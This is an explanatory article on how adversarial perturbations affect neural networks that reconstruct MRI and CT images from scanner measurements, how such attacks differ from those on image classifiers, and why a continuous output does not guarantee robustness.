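# Adversarial perturbations in learned image reconstruction and how they differ from classifier adversarial examples

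## How a network reconstructs an image from measurements

Learned image reconstruction uses neural networks to compute an image from the indirect measurements that a scanner records. Its main medical uses are in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT). A small change to the input can damage the output, as it can in networks that classify photographs. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation when someone has chosen it, within a size limit, to do the most harm. Reconstruction networks return an image rather than a label, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them safer than classifiers. Much of the disagreement concerns what a scanner leaves unmeasured and how a network fills in the missing information.

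### What a scanner records

An MRI scanner uses magnetic field gradients to make the signal from hydrogen nuclei vary with their position in the body. Each reading gives one coefficient of the image's Fourier transform, which is the strength and offset of one pattern of stripes with a certain spacing and direction. The readings form a grid called k-space. Readings near its centre describe broad areas of light and dark, and readings further out describe edges and fine detail. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and records how much of each beam passes through. Taking a logarithm converts each reading into the sum of the tissue's X-ray absorption along one line. These sums, stacked angle by angle, form the sinogram.

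One equation covers both machines:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the image, written as a list of N pixel values, y is the list of m measurements, and e is noise. The matrix A is the forward operator, the known linear map from image to measurements. In MRI it takes the Fourier transform and keeps only the frequencies that the scanner measured; in CT it adds up the pixels along each beam. A reconstruction map is any rule that turns y into an estimate of x. When the data are complete and nearly noiseless, a standard formula is enough. MRI uses an inverse Fourier transform, and CT uses filtered back projection, which sharpens each projection and smears it back across the image.

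However, collecting complete data takes a long time in MRI and exposes patients to more radiation in CT. An MRI scanner collects k-space bit by bit while the patient lies still. In *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025) report that a routine brain examination takes 20 to 30 minutes and estimate that advanced reconstruction from fewer readings could cut this to as little as 5 to 10. Shorter scans also reduce blurring from movement, and they matter most for children and very ill patients. In CT, fewer or weaker beams lower the radiation dose, but filtered back projection amplifies the noise in low-dose data, as *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI* explains, which is one reason iterative methods gradually replaced it.

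### The part of the image that goes unseen

Undersampling leaves part of the image undetermined. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns. If an MRI scanner with one receiver coil collects 25% of k-space, it returns 16,384 measurements (each a complex number, as each pixel is). Because A is linear, its kernel, the set of image changes it maps to zero, must have at least 65,536 − 16,384 = 49,152 dimensions. For example, a stripe pattern at a frequency that the scanner skipped is in the kernel, so adding it to the image at any strength would leave the measurements unchanged.

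So even without noise, infinitely many images fit the same data whenever m is smaller than N. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) starts its analysis from this fact. Collecting the remaining data would determine which image is right, but a better algorithm working on y alone could not.

The count is different for most real MRI scanners, which use several coils at once. Each coil is most sensitive to a different part of the body and records its own copy of the sampled k-space. Eight coils at 25% sampling return 131,072 numbers, twice the number of unknowns, and *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* (Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya, 2025) treats multi-coil MRI as a problem with more measurements than pixels. The kernel may then contain only the zero image. But the coils' views overlap, so much of the data is redundant. The operator is still ill-conditioned,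 which means that some large changes to the image alter the measurements only slightly, perhaps by less than the noise.

### Filling the gap with a hand-made rule

Choosing among the images that fit the measurements requires additional information. Çukur and colleagues describe the usual approach as finding the image x that minimises ‖y − Ax‖² + λΨ(x). The first term penalises disagreement with the measurements. The second penalises images that differ from what we expect a scan to look like, and λ sets the balance between the two.

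Before neural networks, experts designed Ψ by hand. Total-variation (TV) minimisation rests on the observation that much of a medical image consists of fairly uniform regions with sharp borders. It adds up the absolute differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels and looks for the image with the smallest total. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, use it in this form:

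minimise ‖∇x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η

where ∇x lists the differences between neighbours and η is the amount of noise to allow for.

Suppose a scanner measures a row of three pixels and finds that the first is 4 and the other two sum to 8. The rows (4, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 8) both fit. TV minimisation returns (4, 4, 4) because the absolute differences between its neighbouring pixels sum to 0, while those of (4, 0, 8) sum to 4 + 8 = 12. Compared with the squares used in a least-squares method, absolute values favour images with a few large jumps over images with many small ones, which keeps real borders sharp.

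The method works well when its assumption holds, and under suitable conditions it is provably stable. The assumption fails where tissue has fine texture, which degrades the image. Çukur and colleagues mention block-like artefacts. *Physics-Informed Deep Unrolled Network for Portable MR Image Reconstruction* (2025) reports that, in tests on simulated low-field scans, a TV method suppressed undersampling artefacts but left the images too smooth. The method also requires tuning λ or η, and the iterations take time.

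### Four ways to put a network in

In learned methods, training examples determine which images count as plausible. These methods differ mainly in where the network is used in the reconstruction and how often the calculation uses the measurements.

**Post-processing** is the simplest arrangement. A fixed formula first converts the input y into a full-sized image with streaks or ghostly overlaps (aliasing), and a network then cleans it up. In MRI the formula is usually the zero-filled reconstruction, which puts zeros at the missing frequencies and applies the inverse Fourier transform; in CT it is filtered back projection. The network is most often a U-Net, which shrinks the image through several layers to gather context, then enlarges it again, using shortcuts to carry fine detail across. Many versions compute only the correction to add to the first image. This design does not force the final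 image to agree with y, but *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that restricts the correction to the kernel, which preserves the first step's agreement with y.

**Fully learned** reconstruction drops the fixed formula. The best-known example is AUTOMAP, an MRI network that turns raw k-space values into an image. Its first layers must learn something like the inverse Fourier transform from data, and convolutional layers then refine the image. Genzel and colleagues built a similar network with one learned linear layer in place of the formula. For the 256 by 256 example, such a layer alone would have 65,536 × 16,384 weights, about 1.07 billion. The design can work when the forward operator isn't known precisely, but it needs a great many training examples.

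**Unrolled networks** start from the iterative algorithms that solve problems like TV minimisation. The designers fix the number of rounds and replace the hand-made part of each round by a network. MoDL and the end-to-end variational network (E2E-VarNet) are two standard MRI examples, and *FLAT* (2025) describes both as iterative solvers unfolded into trainable stages. In MoDL, a round takes in the current image and passes it through a network, which returns a cleaned version z. A data-consistency step then takes in z and the original measurements y, and returns the image x that minimises

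‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x − z‖²

The image from each round goes into the next, and the last round's image is the result. E2E-VarNet uses a step that needs less computation. It compares the measurements with those the current image would have produced and subtracts a learned fraction of the mismatch.

For a single coil, MoDL's data-consistency step can be solved separately at each frequency. Where the scanner took a reading, the new value is a weighted average of the reading and the network's value. With λ = 0.25, a reading of 10 and a network value of 12 give (10 + 0.25 × 12) / 1.25 = 10.4. At the frequencies the scanner did not measure, which make up the kernel part of the image, the step keeps the network's value.

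Unrolled designs tend to need less training data than fully learned ones. In the low-field comparison they also beat a plain U-Net and a vision transformer that had more parameters. But they are less flexible than the algorithms they imitate. Auras and colleagues point out that running an unrolled network for more rounds than it had in training typically produces severe artefacts.

**Diffusion models** separate the learning from the scanner. Developers add random noise to complete, high-quality images and train a network to remove it, without any undersampled data. To reconstruct a scan, the procedure starts with an image of pure noise. At each step the network takes in the current image and puts out a slightly cleaner one, x̃, and a correction then brings in the measurements:

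x = x̃ + Aᴴ(y − Ax̃)

Here Aᴴ, the adjoint of A, turns a list of measurements back into an image. In single-coil MRI, the correction replaces the network's values with the scanner's measurements wherever they exist. The loop resembles an unrolled network with very many rounds, and *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) makes the same comparison starting from unrolled networks with long chains. Unlike an unrolled network, diffusion usually starts from random noise, so two runs on the same measurements can give different images.

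### Training on pairs

Apart from diffusion models, most of these networks learn from pairs of measurements and true images. Nobody has the true image of a living patient, so developers reconstruct a complete scan by the standard formula and treat the result as x. They then delete part of the k-space data to imitate a fast scan and use the rest as y. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimize the sum of ‖Net_θ(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖² over all pairs, often with a small penalty on large weights. Where complete scans are impractical, developers can split each undersampled scan in two and train the network to predict one part from the other.

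Commercial products use the same method on a large scale. *Enhanced muscle MRI using deep learning* describes a Siemens reconstruction whose developers used 25,000 complete image slices, all from healthy volunteers. *Comparison of respiratory-gated and breath‑hold accelerated T2-weighted sequences for liver MRI* reports that United Imaging, a Chinese manufacturer, used two million images for a U-Net-based system, 98% from human volunteers and the rest from test objects.

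The training set therefore supplies information that the measurements lack. If two kinds of image fit the same measurements y and both occur among the training examples, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how common each is. If one kind is very rare, the network can do well in training while almost ignoring it. Çukur and colleagues warn that features common in the training population can appear in the image of a patient who does not have them. In their brain example, a supervised unrolled network removed artefacts better than the other methods shown but added a few subtle synthetic features.

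### Measuring error and sensitivity

Papers on reconstruction commonly report three measures of error. The normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE) is the size of the difference between the reconstruction x̂ and the true image x, divided by the size of the true image. It is usually calculated as ‖x̂ − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, and 0 is perfect. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error) in decibels, where peak is the brightest possible pixel value, and higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images and averages the results. It equals 1 for identical images.

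All three scores average over the whole image. For example, a 256 by 256 pixel image might have a uniform brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, except for a 5 by 5 pixel lesion that is brighter by 0.3. A reconstruction that erases the lesion but is otherwise perfect would have an NRMSE of about 1.2% and a PSNR of about 45 decibels, both of which look excellent. Çukur and colleagues advise caution for this kind of reason, since the scores can correspond only loosely to a scan's clinical usefulness.

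Sensitivity to perturbations can be measured by the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction map, which is the largest possible ratio of change in output to change in input, ‖Ψ(y₁) − Ψ(y₂)‖ / ‖y₁ − y₂‖, where Ψ now stands for the reconstruction map. If the constant is 50, a change of size 0.01 in the measurements can change the image by at most 0.5. The maximum can be taken over all inputs or only over those near a particular scan, and the local value may be far smaller. A low constant does not imply accuracy, because a map that returned the same grey square for every patient would have a Lipschitz constant of zero.

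### Use in clinics

Learned reconstruction is already sold commercially. GE Healthcare's TrueFidelity for CT was the first on the market, in 2019, according to *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images*, and Siemens, GE and Philips all ship learned reconstruction on their MRI scanners. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, including 103 for CT systems and 100 for MRI systems. These two figures are only a rough guide to how many reconstruction networks are authorised, because the AI in such machines typically handles reconstruction or noise reduction but also tasks like positioning the patient, and they don't measure how many hospitals use the networks.

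Haller et al. (2025) write in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that AI tools for MRI are rapidly entering clinical routine, typically to make scans two to four times faster. Most use a U-Net as their backbone, though manufacturers disclose few details. Çukur and colleagues judge that diffusion and other generative methods remain mainly in basic research.

Evidence about diagnosis has come more slowly than the products. Haller et al. collected 93 studies of certified tools and found that 94% assessed how good the images looked, while only 29% clearly analyzed small lesions separately. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI* (2025) found that only four of the articles it reviewed (19%) demonstrated prospectively how the software affects diagnostic performance.

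## What an attack changes: a label or an image

An adversarial attack is a search for an adversarial perturbation. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which sort photographs into categories, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research. Some of it fits scanners poorly, because the error in a reconstructed image is a matter of degree, whereas a label is either right or wrong. People also can't check raw k-space data by looking at it, as they can with a photograph.

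### From scores to a label

A classifier computes a score for each category and returns the category with the highest one. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, write this as

k(x) = argmax f_l(x)

where f_l(x) is the score of category l for the input x, and the maximum runs over all the categories. In a neural network the scores normally change continuously with the pixels. The label stays the same as long as one category leads, and then switches all at once. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which this switch happens, because two categories tie for the highest score. The margin of an image is its distance from the nearest point on the boundary.

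No training method can remove the jump. Suppose a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", and we gradually blend the first into the second. Whatever label the halfway image gets, at least one half of the path has different labels at its two ends. If we keep halving the path and choosing a half whose ends have different labels, the pieces shrink towards a single image, and there are images with different labels as close to it as we like. The same argument works along any continuous path, so on a connected set of inputs, a classifier avoids a jump only if it gives every input the same label. If we code the labels as 0 and 1, the jump makes the classifier's Lipschitz constant infinite.

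Trained networks are vulnerable because of where they place the boundary between labels. Having a boundary is not itself a defect, since a person sorting the same photographs would have one too. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) gives the usual explanation that test images lie close to the learned boundary, so a slight alteration moves them across it.

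Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state the attack formally. For an image x with the correct label c, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ with

k(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The size ‖δ‖ can be the ordinary length of δ (the ℓ₂ norm) or the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, researchers most often allow each value to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which no δ within the limit changes the label. Researchers cannot try every δ, so published figures are the share of images on which a set of strong attacks failed, and the true robust accuracy may be lower.

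### Ten thousand small changes

A linear classifier shows how a tiny change to an image can change its label. For example, a classifier could take grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and calculate a score by multiplying each of the 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The image in this example has a score of 0.5.

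The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.005 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, so all 10,000 lower it by 0.5. This puts the image on the boundary, and any larger change of the same kind changes the label from cat to dog. A change of 0.005 is little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. The whole perturbation has length √10,000 × 0.005 = 0.5, which equals the margin because the list of weights has length 1.

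If every pixel again changes by 0.005, but a separate coin toss decides whether each one gets brighter or darker, the perturbation has the same length but most of its effects on the score cancel. The score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.00005 = 0.005, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieved. For random changes to move the score by a typical 0.5, each pixel would have to change by half the brightness range, and even then only about one attempt in six would move the image across the boundary.

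The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi et al., 2018) derives this square-root rule for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that it also holds for nonlinear classifiers whose boundary curves only slightly. An image can therefore lie very near the boundary and still keep its label under a good deal of random noise, so tests with random noise alone would make such a classifier look safe.

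### Explanations of the small margins

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to argue that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear models. In a linear model, the attacker's effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same. Earlier suggestions had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's training loss depends on each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a simple linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method finds the exact worst case, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

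One step of this kind also fools deep networks, which supported the explanation. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise and found that an image and its adversarial version generally lie in different linear pieces of the network. The network was also less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The calculations for linear models still hold, but they do not fully explain deep networks.

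In the same year, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues traced the problem to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Photographs contain what they called non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the category but that people don't notice and small perturbations can reverse. In their most striking experiment, they trained a new network on images that had been perturbed towards a wrong category and labelled with that category. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the perturbations must carry real information about the categories.

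Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated this experiment's result but consider the theory incomplete. They made adversarial images that fool one network but not copies trained from other random starting points. After the small rotations, crops and colour shifts used in training, the network classified about 86% of these images correctly again, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial images. They attribute these images to bugs in one particular set of weights. Weak attacks often relied on such bugs, while stronger attacks relied mostly on non-robust features.

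Two newer explanations concern how networks store and divide up their inputs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the observation that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once so that their interference adds up. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this reduction with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Training against attacks makes the network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent. Salvatore and colleagues look at geometry. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to one category vary in about 3,060 independent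 directions, while real photographs of one category vary in about 20. A region that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every image.

These accounts overlap, and according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the field accepts that no single one covers every case. None of them has led to a solution. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

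### The attack on a reconstruction

A reconstruction network has no decision boundary at which its output switches from one category to another. Auras and colleagues describe how this reverses the search for an attack. For a classifier, we look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but for a reconstruction, they fix the size of the perturbation and look for the one that does the most damage.

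The attacker's aim changes as well. With a classifier, a large effect on the scores may be useless. Raising the cat image's score from 0.5 to 5 is a big change, but it only moves the image further from the boundary. Balda and colleagues point out that regression, where the output is a set of continuous values, has no natural margin of this kind, so it is enough to make the output change as much as possible. Genzel and colleagues use this objective:

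maximise ‖Rec(Ax + e) − x‖₂ subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ η

Here Rec is the reconstruction map, x the true image, Ax its noiseless measurements, e the perturbation and η the budget.

Attackers usually solve it with projected gradient ascent. The attacker starts with a random e of length at most η, reconstructs an image from Ax + e and computes its error. Backpropagation, also used in training, then computes how each entry of e affects that error. The attacker moves e a small step in the direction that raises the error most. If e is now longer than η, the attacker projects it by scaling it back to length η. The attacker repeats these steps with the new e, often hundreds of times.

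The method requires full access to the network, and it can get stuck on a perturbation that is worse than similar ones but not the worst possible. Genzel and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the worst result, which is still only a lower limit on the possible damage. Darestani and colleagues do not rank methods by small differences, because the search may have found the worst case for one method and missed it for another.

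Studies also differ in what they compare the attacked image with. Genzel and colleagues use the true image x, whereas Auras and colleagues use the network's own output from unperturbed measurements. Comparing with the network's output requires no ground truth, but it ignores errors already present before the attack. The two error figures differ by at most the error of the unperturbed reconstruction, so the choice matters little for an accurate network.

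The distance measure can matter more. In a one-dimensional test, Auras and colleagues reconstructed signals made of flat stretches and sudden jumps from half as many measurements as unknowns. Under attack, the TV reconstruction changed noticeably in ℓ₂ distance, but it kept every jump and the direction of each. Someone who needs exact brightness would call that a failure, but someone who only needs to know where the borders are might not.

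### Noise-to-error curves

An attack on a classifier either changes a photograph's label or doesn't, so a success rate can summarize the results over a test set. An attack on a reconstruction changes the image by an amount that grows steadily with the error in the measurements. For example, if a reconstruction multiplies one of its measurements by 10, an error of 0.05 in that measurement becomes 0.5 in the image, and an error of 0.1 becomes 1. Reporting a success rate for these attacks therefore requires choosing how large an image error counts as a success.

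Genzel and colleagues plot noise-to-error curves, which show the relative error of the reconstruction, ‖Rec(Ax + e) − x‖₂/‖x‖₂, against the size of the perturbation relative to the measurements, η/‖Ax‖₂. One curve shows the error under the worst perturbations they can find, and the other shows the average error over many random draws of statistical noise of the same typical size.

Each curve's height at the left edge is the error on clean measurements, and its slope shows how quickly the error grows with noise. For example, one method's error might start at 2% and reach 20% when the perturbation is 4% of the measurements, while another's starts at 6% and reaches 14%. The first method is more accurate on clean measurements but less robust, and a comparison at a single noise level would not show both differences. The gap between a method's two curves shows how much worse a chosen perturbation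 is than a random one. If a classical method has a similar gap, the gap alone is not evidence of a fault in neural networks.

When the input and output are both ordinary images, a single number can compare how much an attack degrades each. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked networks for tasks such as colourisation and deblurring. They divided the PSNR between the clean and attacked inputs by the PSNR between the resulting outputs. If the PSNR is 40 decibels for the inputs and 20 for the outputs, the ratio is 2. Random noise gave a ratio close to 1 because it degraded the input and output about equally.

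### Where the perturbation enters

Researchers have added perturbations at different stages of imaging. Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, note that one early study of MRI networks perturbed the image, while a later one perturbed the measurements.

If we add a change r to the image, the scanner records A(x + r), so the measurements change by Ar. Any part of r in the kernel of A has no effect on them. The correct reconstruction also changes, because the object in the scanner is now x + r.

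If we perturb the measurements instead, the true image stays the same and e can be anything within the budget, including errors that no image could produce. In the earlier example with eight coils, the scanner returned twice as many numbers as the image has unknowns, so real images can account for at most half of the independent directions in which the measurements can vary. Variation in the remaining directions can only come from noise, faults or interference.

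An attack on a post-processing network can also perturb the rough image that a fixed formula passes to it. Genzel and colleagues criticize an early CT study because its perturbations did not correspond to noise in the measurements. Attacking the rough image can reveal something about the network, but the attack may use patterns that no error in a sinogram would create.

### Aiming at a particular picture

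The objective above is untargeted because the attacker accepts any damage to the reconstruction. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an image t in advance and chooses e within the budget to minimise ‖Rec(y + e) − t‖₂, where y is the unperturbed measurements. The attacker can choose any image as the target, whereas a targeted attack on a classifier is limited to a short list of wrong labels.

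A localised attack uses a target that differs from the correct picture only in one small area. Gandikota and colleagues changed the number on a speed-limit sign from 30 to 90 in the output of networks that sharpen blurred photographs. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, did something similar to MRI networks, with a short white line in the middle of the image as their target. They minimise the sum of two averages:

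mean of |Rec(y + e) − t|² inside the chosen area + mean of |Rec(y + e) − Rec(y)|² outside it

The first term adds the line, and the second keeps the rest of the image as it was. Averaging the two areas separately matters because a 50-pixel area would contribute almost nothing to a plain sum over 65,536 pixels, so the attacker could score well on the objective without adding the line.

Localised attacks are closer to what worries doctors. As the earlier lesion example showed, erasing a small lesion barely changes the whole-image error. An untargeted attack that maximises total error is unlikely to concentrate on a lesion, because spreading faint damage across the image can increase the error far more. A good noise-to-error curve therefore doesn't rule out a small perturbation that adds or removes a lesion.

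### Measurements that nobody looks at

Most definitions of an adversarial example for classifiers rely on a human observer. Balda and colleagues make this explicit by adding an ideal classifier that represents the naked eye and requiring that its label stay the same. In practice, researchers replace this condition with the limit ε, which they set low enough that people see no difference.

Clinicians don't diagnose from k-space or sinograms, so "imperceptible" has no direct meaning there. Buğday and colleagues therefore compared the zero-filled images made from the clean and perturbed data, and judged them visually indistinguishable. The average NRMSE between the images was 2% or less. For a single coil, comparing the images this way is nearly the same as measuring the size of the perturbation in k-space, because the inverse Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves length.

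The scanner's own noise is a better standard for judging a perturbation's size. If each of m readings carries noise of typical size σ, the total noise has a length of about σ√m. With 16,384 readings and σ = 0.01, that is 0.01 × 128 = 1.28. A perturbation of this length or less is no larger than the error already in every scan, so its size alone would not reveal it. It may still do far more harm than the noise because, as in the linear classifier, its effects add up while those of random noise mostly cancel.

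### When the perturbation is a real feature

The objective treats x as the right answer whatever e may be. Suppose, however, that e equals Ar, where r is the picture of a lesion. The network then receives

Ax + Ar = A(x + r)

which is exactly what the scanner would record, apart from noise, from a patient who has the lesion. A network that shows it has read the data correctly, and one that leaves it out would also miss it in a real patient. Yet a localised attack with this lesion as its target would count the correct reading as a complete success for the attacker. With photographs, the condition about the human observer excludes such cases. Turning a 3 into an 8 by adding ink is no adversarial attack, because people would see an 8 as well.

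In reconstruction, the perturbation budget does not exclude real changes to the image, such as a lesion. The lesion in the earlier example covers 25 pixels and is 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, so r has length √25 × 0.3 = 1.5. The uniform image around it has length 0.5 × 256 = 128. If the Fourier transform is scaled to preserve length, the lesion changes the measurements by at most 1.5, or about 1.2% of their total size. That is close to the length of the noise in the last example, and many experiments allow perturbations of this size or larger.

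Genzel and colleagues tested networks on simulated images made of ellipses. Under the strongest attacks, the networks produced false ellipses. When the researchers reconstructed the perturbed MRI measurements with TV minimisation, which had not been trained on ellipses, the same shapes appeared. In the CT version, the shapes were already visible after filtered back projection, before the network processed the image. They concluded that the attack had added real features to the measurements.

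This check shows that a feature is present in the data, but not how strong it should look. A network might still turn a faint trace into a bright structure, and Genzel and colleagues saw something like this in a network trained without noise. Comparing the feature's brightness across methods would be more informative than only checking whether it is present.

### Instability, hallucination and lost detail

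People often use these three terms together, but each describes a different failure, and a method can have one without the others.

A reconstruction method is unstable if a small difference between two sets of measurements can cause a large difference between the resulting images. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, in effect call a method stable if its Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen tolerance, which can be checked without the true image. An unstable method may not produce anything that looks real. For example, it may amplify noise and cover the image in speckle, which a radiologist would notice at once.

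A hallucination is a realistic-looking detail that the true image lacks, so finding one requires the true image or at least better data. Hallucinations can occur without a perturbation. A network that drew the same normal-looking blood vessel into every scan would be stable but would hallucinate in every patient without that vessel. Bhadra and colleagues use the word only for false structures that come from the method's prior assumptions and that the measurements could not have supplied. This excludes artefacts from, say, a wrong model of the scanner. Buğday and colleagues also use it for features that the network removes.

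Lost detail, where a real feature fails to appear, is in one respect the opposite of instability, because a lesion changes the measurements but hardly changes the output. Smoothing makes a method more stable and also erases small structures. Genzel and colleagues mention that the winning networks in a public MRI competition missed some tiny abnormalities, but point out that undersampling may have destroyed part of that information before it reached any network. Darestani and colleagues therefore run separate tests for adversarial perturbations, recovery of small features, and patients or scanners that differ from those in the training data.

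An attack on a reconstruction can cause any of these failures, and a single error value is not enough to tell which one occurred. The table compares the two kinds of attack.

| | Classifier | Reconstruction network |
|---|---|---|
| **Output** | One label from a fixed list | An image, which can change by any amount |
| **Success criterion** | The label becomes wrong | No natural threshold: the largest error within the budget, or closeness to a chosen target |
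| **Size measure** | Change to the pixels, small enough that people do not notice | Change to the measurements, relative to their total size or to the scanner's noise |
| **Reference answer** | The original label, which people would still give | The true image or the unperturbed reconstruction, unless the perturbation encodes a real feature |

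## Does a continuous output protect a reconstruction network?

Genzel and colleagues thought it would be odd for reconstruction networks to be as fragile as classifiers. They reasoned that a classifier sorts its inputs into a few discrete labels, which gives it a "vulnerable" decision boundary that an attacker can push an input across. Reconstruction is regression, with an output that varies continuously within a large set of possible images. Many reconstruction problems also have robust and accurate algorithms, such as TV minimisation, and designers often use these as templates for networks, so severe instability in those networks would be surprising.

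They offered this reasoning as grounds for running experiments, not as a proof. The experiments led them to conclude that adversarial examples do "not naturally carry over" from classification to reconstruction, but they said they were not claiming that every deep-learning method is stable. The reasoning is worth checking separately from the experiments because, if it is right, it also applies to networks that nobody has attacked yet.

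### A ramp can be as bad as a step

A step function of a number t is 0 when t is negative and 1 otherwise. A ramp function is also 0 when t is negative, but then rises with a slope of 1,000 until it reaches 1 at t = 0.001. The ramp is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. An attacker who can change t by 0.001 can move either function from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change t by only 0.0001 can change the ramp by at most 0.1, but can still change the step by 1. Continuity therefore helps only against perturbations smaller than the width of the ramp, and a scanner's noise may be much larger than that.

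Standard reconstruction networks are continuous and have finite Lipschitz constants on any bounded range of inputs, but this guarantees little because the constants can be very large. If each of 20 layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the upper bound for the whole network is a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The true constant may be far lower, but a continuous output does not ensure that it is.

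A classifier's label has an advantage over a reconstructed image, because the label does not change until the input reaches a decision boundary. If a reconstruction map multiplies one combination of measurements by 1,000, it does so for every patient, so a small perturbation of that combination can distort any patient's image.

Even so, the argument is right that a continuous output limits the damage when the reconstruction map has a small Lipschitz constant. In the earlier cat-and-dog classifier, the score had a Lipschitz constant of only 1, yet a perturbation of length 0.5 brought the image to the boundary, where the label changes completely. If a reconstruction map has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation of that length can change the reconstructed image by a length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over 256 by 256 pixels, this change is about 0.002 per pixel, which is too small to see.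 Concentrated on the 25 pixels of the earlier lesion, it is 0.1 per pixel, or a third of the lesion's extra brightness. We therefore need to know what makes a map's Lipschitz constant large.

### Realistic images can require steep maps

Requiring realistic images is one cause of steepness. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) illustrates this with a single number in place of an image. A network has to estimate the true value x from y, the sum of x and noise. Both x and the noise come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

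The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is y/2, which is very stable because its slope is only 0.5. But for any given y, the true values scatter around y/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, while the estimates all lie on the line. A network trained to produce pairs of estimates and measurements that look just like real pairs must reproduce this scatter. Without a source of randomness, it can do so only by swinging up and down as y changes. Going from 0.7 below the line to 0.7 above it while y changes by 0.01 takes a slope of about 140. When Ohayon and colleagues trained networks with this aim and reduced a penalty on sensitivity, the outputs became erratic in this way.

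Their theorem covers any reconstruction map that always gives the same output for the same input, as long as the measurements do not fully determine the image. It bounds the Lipschitz constant K from below:

K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of reconstructions paired with their measurements and the distribution of true images paired with theirs. It measures how far one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the problem. As the reconstructions become more realistic and more consistent with the data, W approaches zero and K grows without limit.

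The theorem doesn't give a number for any particular network, because m₁ and m₂ are unknown in practice. K is also the steepest slope anywhere, which might occur only at unusual inputs. But Ohayon and colleagues tested networks that enlarge small photographs, and those with a lower W were also less robust on average. The result matters most for networks trained to produce realistic detail. Networks trained on squared error tend to average the plausible images, which blurs their output and can keep it stable. The theorem doesn't cover diffusion models that start from random noise, since they can produce different outputs from the same measurements.

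### Classifiers have continuous scores, and some are robust

Classifiers also resemble reconstruction networks in this respect, because their scores are normally continuous and only the label changes abruptly. The label is constant on each side of the decision boundary, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers with full access to the network therefore usually follow the gradient of the scores or the training loss, just as attackers of reconstruction networks follow the gradient of the image error.

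A classifier can be robust even though its output is discrete. For example, a program might label photographs "day" or "night" by their average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. If day photographs average at least 0.7 and night photographs at most 0.2, a boundary at 0.45 is at least 0.25 from every photograph's average. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, can shift the average by no more than that, so the attack never changes a label.

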